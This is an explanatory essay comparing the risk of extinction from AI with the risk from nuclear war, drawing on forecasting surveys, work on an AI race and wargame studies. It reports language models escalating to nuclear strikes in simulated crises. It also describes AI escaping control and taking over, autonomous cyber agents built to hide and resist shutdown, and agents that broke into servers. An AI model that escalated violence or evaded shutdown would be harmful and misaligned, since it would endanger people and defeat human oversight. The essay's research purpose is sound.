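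The superforecasters' nuclear extinction forecast looks too high. It implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while Oman guessed that the chance was at most one in 10,000 even in a very severe nuclear winter. Grilo's estimate is more than a million times lower than the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters did overestimate this risk, the extinction risk from AI should exceed the nuclear risk by more than the table shows.

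Those who doubted that AI would kill everyone also mentioned people in remote places, arguing that reaching them would be extremely difficult logistically and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort. Those who were more worried gave reasons like those of Soares and Christiano, including competition for resources and wars between AI systems. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI received the highest extinction forecasts because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

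### Other estimates

An earlier survey found the same reversal as the tournament. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford how likely various dangers were to kill large numbers of people by 2100. The median estimate of the chance of killing at least a billion people was 10% for nuclear wars and 5% for superintelligent AI. For extinction, the medians were 1% for nuclear wars and 5% for AI. The respondents apparently expected that an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

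In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. That is a ratio of 100 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 in the superforecasters' extinction forecasts. Part of the difference may arise because existential catastrophe, unlike extinction, includes takeovers that people survive.

In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents did not estimate nuclear risk, so their answers can't be used to rank the two risks.

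Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger sample of 110 nuclear experts, along with 41 superforecasters, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They asked about a much smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave this a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*.

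The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, eighty times the later survey's 10 million. Any war that meets the larger threshold also meets the smaller one, so the later survey's forecast should be higher. The later survey covers 21 years instead of 28, but adjusting for that only lowers the tournament figure to about 1.4%. The two surveys had different participants and took place in different years, and the mismatch suggests that differences of a factor of two between such numbers mean little.

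The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far experts and skilled forecasters agree on the chance of nuclear use and of escalation afterwards. It treats the amount of disagreement as a sign of how uncertain the forecasts are.

In its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which followed from a law that the US Congress passed in 2022, the RAND Corporation examined asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear conflict and AI, but declined to reduce all six to a single number. It had good reason to, because geologists can use past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Putting both on one scale can make a judgement look like a measurement. However, governments still have to divide money between the hazards, and without numbers the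 reasons for their choices are harder to check.

| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Horizon | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey (2008) | Conference participants | At least 1 billion dead | 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| Oxford survey (2008) | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 1% | 5% |
| Ord (2020) | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament (2022) | 88 superforecasters | More than 10% dead within five years | 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
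| Tournament (2022) | 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 alive | 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Tournament (2022) | 13 nuclear experts, 30 AI experts | More than 10% dead within five years | 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament (2022) | 13 nuclear experts, 29 AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 alive | 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues (2024) | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years | Not asked | 5% or 10% |
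| Williams and colleagues (2024) | 110 experts | At least 10 million dead | 2045 | 5% | Not asked |
| Williams and colleagues (2024) | 41 superforecasters | At least 10 million dead | 2045 | 1% | Not asked |
| RAND (2024) | RAND's researchers | Six hazards compared | No forecast | No single number | No single number |

Wherever the table gives estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe for both dangers, the estimate for AI is 5 to 100 times as high. For mass death, the ranking is mixed. The estimates for AI also vary more. Published estimates of the risk of extinction or something similar from nuclear war range from 0.005% to about 1.6%, a factor of roughly 300. For AI, Hadshar lists estimates from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000.

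### Why sceptics and worried experts did not converge

Four months of discussion changed few minds in the tournament. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in effective altruism. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI.

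Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants whose estimates fell, three said they had changed their estimates because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

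The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless in a rich economy would not count, so the 20% figure leaves out much of what worries people about gradual disempowerment.

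The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the participants hadn't engaged or had misunderstood each other, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. It also looked for disagreements that events would settle by 2030. One of the best questions it found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

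That is partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of being made. If one were made, they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, according to 80,000 Hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real servers but could not keep their access, so their attack doesn't settle the question.

The evidence fits the other two explanations better. One is that the groups have different expectations about the distant future. Both gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause some very bad outcome in the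 next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

The last explanation is that the two groups differ in general outlook. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group began with what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and it is hard to see what observation before 2030 would refute either.

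Sceptics in this sense were not necessarily complacent. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

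| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

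The experts' results on AI do not show that their extinction forecasts are right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they expected more progress than there was. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-run risk. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change, although the group median did somewhat better than individuals.

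The errors about AI progress still matter for the comparison with nuclear war. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, their median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%. If someone now considers such AI almost certain by 2070 but otherwise agrees with the superforecasters, they should therefore put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1%, roughly 13 times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war.

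The superforecasters were not asked to revise their forecast of an AI catastrophe. If it rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13% to about 9%, well above the 4% for nuclear weapons, and AI would be the greater danger at both thresholds. Astral Codex Ten gets a similar result from Metaculus, where the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in mid-2022 to 15% a year later. A proportional rise would take the superforecasters' forecast to about 5%.

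This is an inference about what the superforecasters ought to think now. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts. Nuclear risk may also have changed since 2022. Still, people who quote the superforecasters' 4% and 2.13% as current are relying on views about AI progress that have proved too conservative.

### How far to trust the numbers

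The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only some of the participants. He also thought 59 questions were too many for anyone to discuss the important ones properly.

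The superforecasters' record is also limited, because they earned it on questions that resolved within a couple of years, which let them learn from their mistakes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that forecasting contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Forecasts of extinction will never get useful feedback. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

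Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this lack of feedback helps to explain why nobody changed their forecasts. People who are unlikely to be proved wrong can look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In the paper's data, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

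Reciprocal scoring is meant to replace the missing feedback, but it rewards people for knowing what others think. The best scorers gave lower risk estimates. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their forecasts may deserve extra weight because of their skill. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters, and many of them know one another and had discussed forecasts for years.

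The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 2%. When they asked the public for the chance of extinction as odds (1 in so many) instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that superforecasters and experts would probably be less affected, because they are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change their answers by a factor of a thousand, and the organisers did not test for it in the tournament.

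Such effects also appear in AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from humans failing to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways that advances in AI could lead to that outcome.

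Very small probabilities are also difficult to check. A forecaster who gives many events a 30% chance can soon see whether about 30% of them happen. If the forecaster gives each event a 0.1% chance, it would take about a thousand events to expect even one to happen. There is little reason to think anyone can reliably distinguish a 0.074% chance from a 0.01% chance.

The ranking of the two risks is somewhat more reliable than the probabilities. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons, so some of their disagreement seems to reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general. That general view would affect both of a person's estimates and partly cancel out in a comparison between them. Groups that disagree about almost everything else also rate AI as more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. There are reasons for this ranking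 that don't depend on the estimates, since a nuclear winter would end, while an AI could keep looking for survivors. But these groups had read many of the same writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

The participants did not rank their priorities by probability. When the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had $50 billion to divide in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. Hadshar suggests the superforecasters thought AI risk should get less money than nuclear risk overall but was more underfunded.

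## How each danger can bring on the other

The forecasters in these surveys answered separate questions about nuclear weapons and AI. Their answers can't simply be added together to give the combined risk, because either danger could make the other more likely. Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the usual example of a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use worse weapons. They argue that AI far below human level could also be a risk factor, partly because competition over it could increase the chance of armed conflict.

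### Three dangers of an AI race

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A state might lose the race. The race might start a war, which could turn nuclear. The superintelligence might also escape human control, and then both states would lose.

They consider the first two dangers new versions of old problems. Before 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, and each had reason to fear both war and falling behind. But whichever navy had more battleships would still control them. The third danger is new because the AI that states are competing to build could take power from all of them.

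The danger of misaligned AI also gives rivals a reason to help each other. A state may want its rival to lose a race or a war, but it gains nothing if the rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore think a state that finds better ways to align AI should share them. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

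They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and the United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But if American leaders keep saying there is a race, China may decide it has to join one.

### How AI could lead to war

AI could speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. This might tempt a state to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every state would stick to this. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and automation might appeal to a weaker state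 that was losing ground.

AI could also influence a decision that a human formally makes. If software interprets the warnings and drafts the options, a leader with ten minutes to decide may do little more than approve one. Stanislav Petrov rejected the false alarm of 1983 because an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI system might miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could mislead it. They acknowledge that AI could also reduce the risk of war, since it might be less prone to panic and could help states check that others were obeying arms control agreements.

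Some analysts fear that AI could end nuclear deterrence, although Fearon expects countermeasures to preserve it. He may well be right about the technology, but a state that wrongly believed its weapons would soon be useless might still use them early in a crisis. Such a state would also be hard to reassure, because inspectors can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

A state that feared falling permanently behind might attack its rival's AI programme while it still could, like the declining side in the bargaining model. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this. Leaders may think of superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could frighten leaders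 at least as much. An AI race would also make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to attack a rival for trying to build it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control of their own AI.

Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could prevent an AI race from getting out of hand. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try.

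Critics include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who replied in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues cite them in arguing that it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. And if better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, there might be no obvious target.

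Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while two governments could easily disagree about whether a particular AI project was a bid for dominance. A state might wait for proof and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a needless war. The threat of sabotage could slow an AI race, but it would also create a new way for a war to begin.

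AI might also produce new weapons. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at the University of Cambridge, asked whether military AI could kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They thought swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to do so soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction are cheaper. They were much more worried about the use of AI in and around nuclear forces. Some analysts also fear that AI could help states or terrorists invent biological weapons that are hard to defend against.

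### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how language models, AI systems trained largely on text, behave in imaginary crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another early study, without nuclear options, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

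For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what it intended to do. It then secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

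At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and in the other two cases OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme but an accident led to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

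Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial. The games had winners and losers, and some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again, which encouraged it to take risks. There were only 21 games, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so the effect of the deadline is hard to isolate.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, but to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

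The models also gave inconsistent advice. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because it may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. They had no human answers for comparison, and their fixed list of options left out steps such as private negotiation.

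A third experiment shows how much the results depend on the set-up. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country whose enemy could not retaliate. The instructions made no mention of civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. In one version the country was already winning, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched a strike in 40% of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese runs. When Touchent told the model to do all its reasoning in English, the rate in the English runs rose to 93%.

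GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate multiple-choice questions about crises | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against a nuclear-armed opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same kind of game with a time limit | Every game |
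| Touchent | One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version and language |

These figures are in different units, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. We can't use any of them to estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The experiments are better evidence that a model's advice can change when a question is reworded slightly, or even when it is repeated word for word, so a leader who asked only once could not tell whether the advice would vary.

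### How war and rivalry could lead to loss of control

Rivalry between states could make AI more dangerous even without a war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for safety research. They also expect it to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems, and to discourage American and Chinese researchers from working together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

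Competition also gives the least cautious developer the most influence. If five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them deploys it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race to get well ahead because it would then have time to slow down and work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan would work only if China did not attack first and American leaders used their lead for safety. Aschenbrenner is right that a state with a comfortable lead can be more cautious than one in a close contest. But racing might not produce a comfortable lead, and a government that had raced to get ahead might be reluctant to give up any of its lead.

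States may also rely on AI weapons before they understand them. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. A state could use such agents to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, and a weaker state might want one that would retaliate even if the state's leaders were dead. Dubber and Lazar expect these incentives to push states to use the agents before fully testing them. An agent that escaped control could copy itself and keep running, whereas a robot tank would soon run out of fuel.

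When they wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they thought the hardest part would be getting it to choose its own actions reliably once inside a network. The attack on Hugging Face a year later makes that look less difficult. A runaway cyberweapon would still fall far short of an AI takeover, since it might have no goal beyond its original targets. But its designers would have built it to hide and to survive attempts to shut it down, and both abilities would make any loss of control hard to reverse.

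A large war might also delay AI. Fighting over Taiwan could destroy chip factories, and a nuclear war could destroy data centres and the power stations that supply them. That would postpone the danger of a takeover, perhaps by decades, but the war could leave governments less able to handle AI once its development resumed. It is therefore unclear whether a nuclear war would raise or lower the long-run chance of a takeover, though there is a stronger case that rivalry before a war would raise it.

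### Counting a nuclear war that an AI race caused

Suppose a state learns that its rival's AI is rapidly improving itself and bombs the rival's data centres. The conflict turns nuclear, and a billion people die. It seems natural to count this as a nuclear catastrophe, because nuclear weapons killed them. Someone could also count it as an AI catastrophe, even though no AI system disobeyed anyone, because the war would not have happened without the AI race. A forecaster who answered separate questions about the two dangers might include it in both answers.

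Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Assume that there is a 50% chance of an AI race this century. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 6% with a race and 2% without one, which gives

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4%

Half of this 4% is due to the race, because the chance would be 2% without one. Assume also that an AI takeover has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. Suppose that one in 50 nuclear catastrophes and one in five takeover catastrophes kill everyone, which is close to the ratios in the superforecasters' forecasts.

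| Where the wars due to the race are counted | Catastrophe: nuclear | Catastrophe: AI | Catastrophe: sum | Extinction: nuclear | Extinction: AI | Extinction: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear | 4% | 2% | 6% | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.48% |
| Under AI | 2% | 4% | 6% | 0.04% | 0.44% | 0.48% |
| Under both | 4% | 4% | 8% | 0.08% | 0.44% | 0.52% |

Moving these wars from one column to the other reverses the ranking for catastrophe, although nothing about the world has changed. Counting them in both columns makes the two dangers look equal and raises the sum to 8%, when the true chance of a catastrophe is 6%. AI is by far the larger extinction risk in every row, because so few nuclear wars would kill everyone that counting them differently barely changes the figures.

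In practice, nobody could sort the wars this neatly. In a century with a race, a third of the 6% chance of nuclear catastrophe would have existed anyway, and historians might never agree on whether a particular war would have happened without the race.

Someone deciding what to prevent doesn't need to assign each catastrophe to a single danger. In the example, abolishing nuclear weapons would remove 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Never building advanced AI would also remove 4 points, 2 from takeover and 2 from wars caused by the race to build it. Both figures are correct. They add up to more than the total risk of 6% because either policy would prevent the wars caused by the race.
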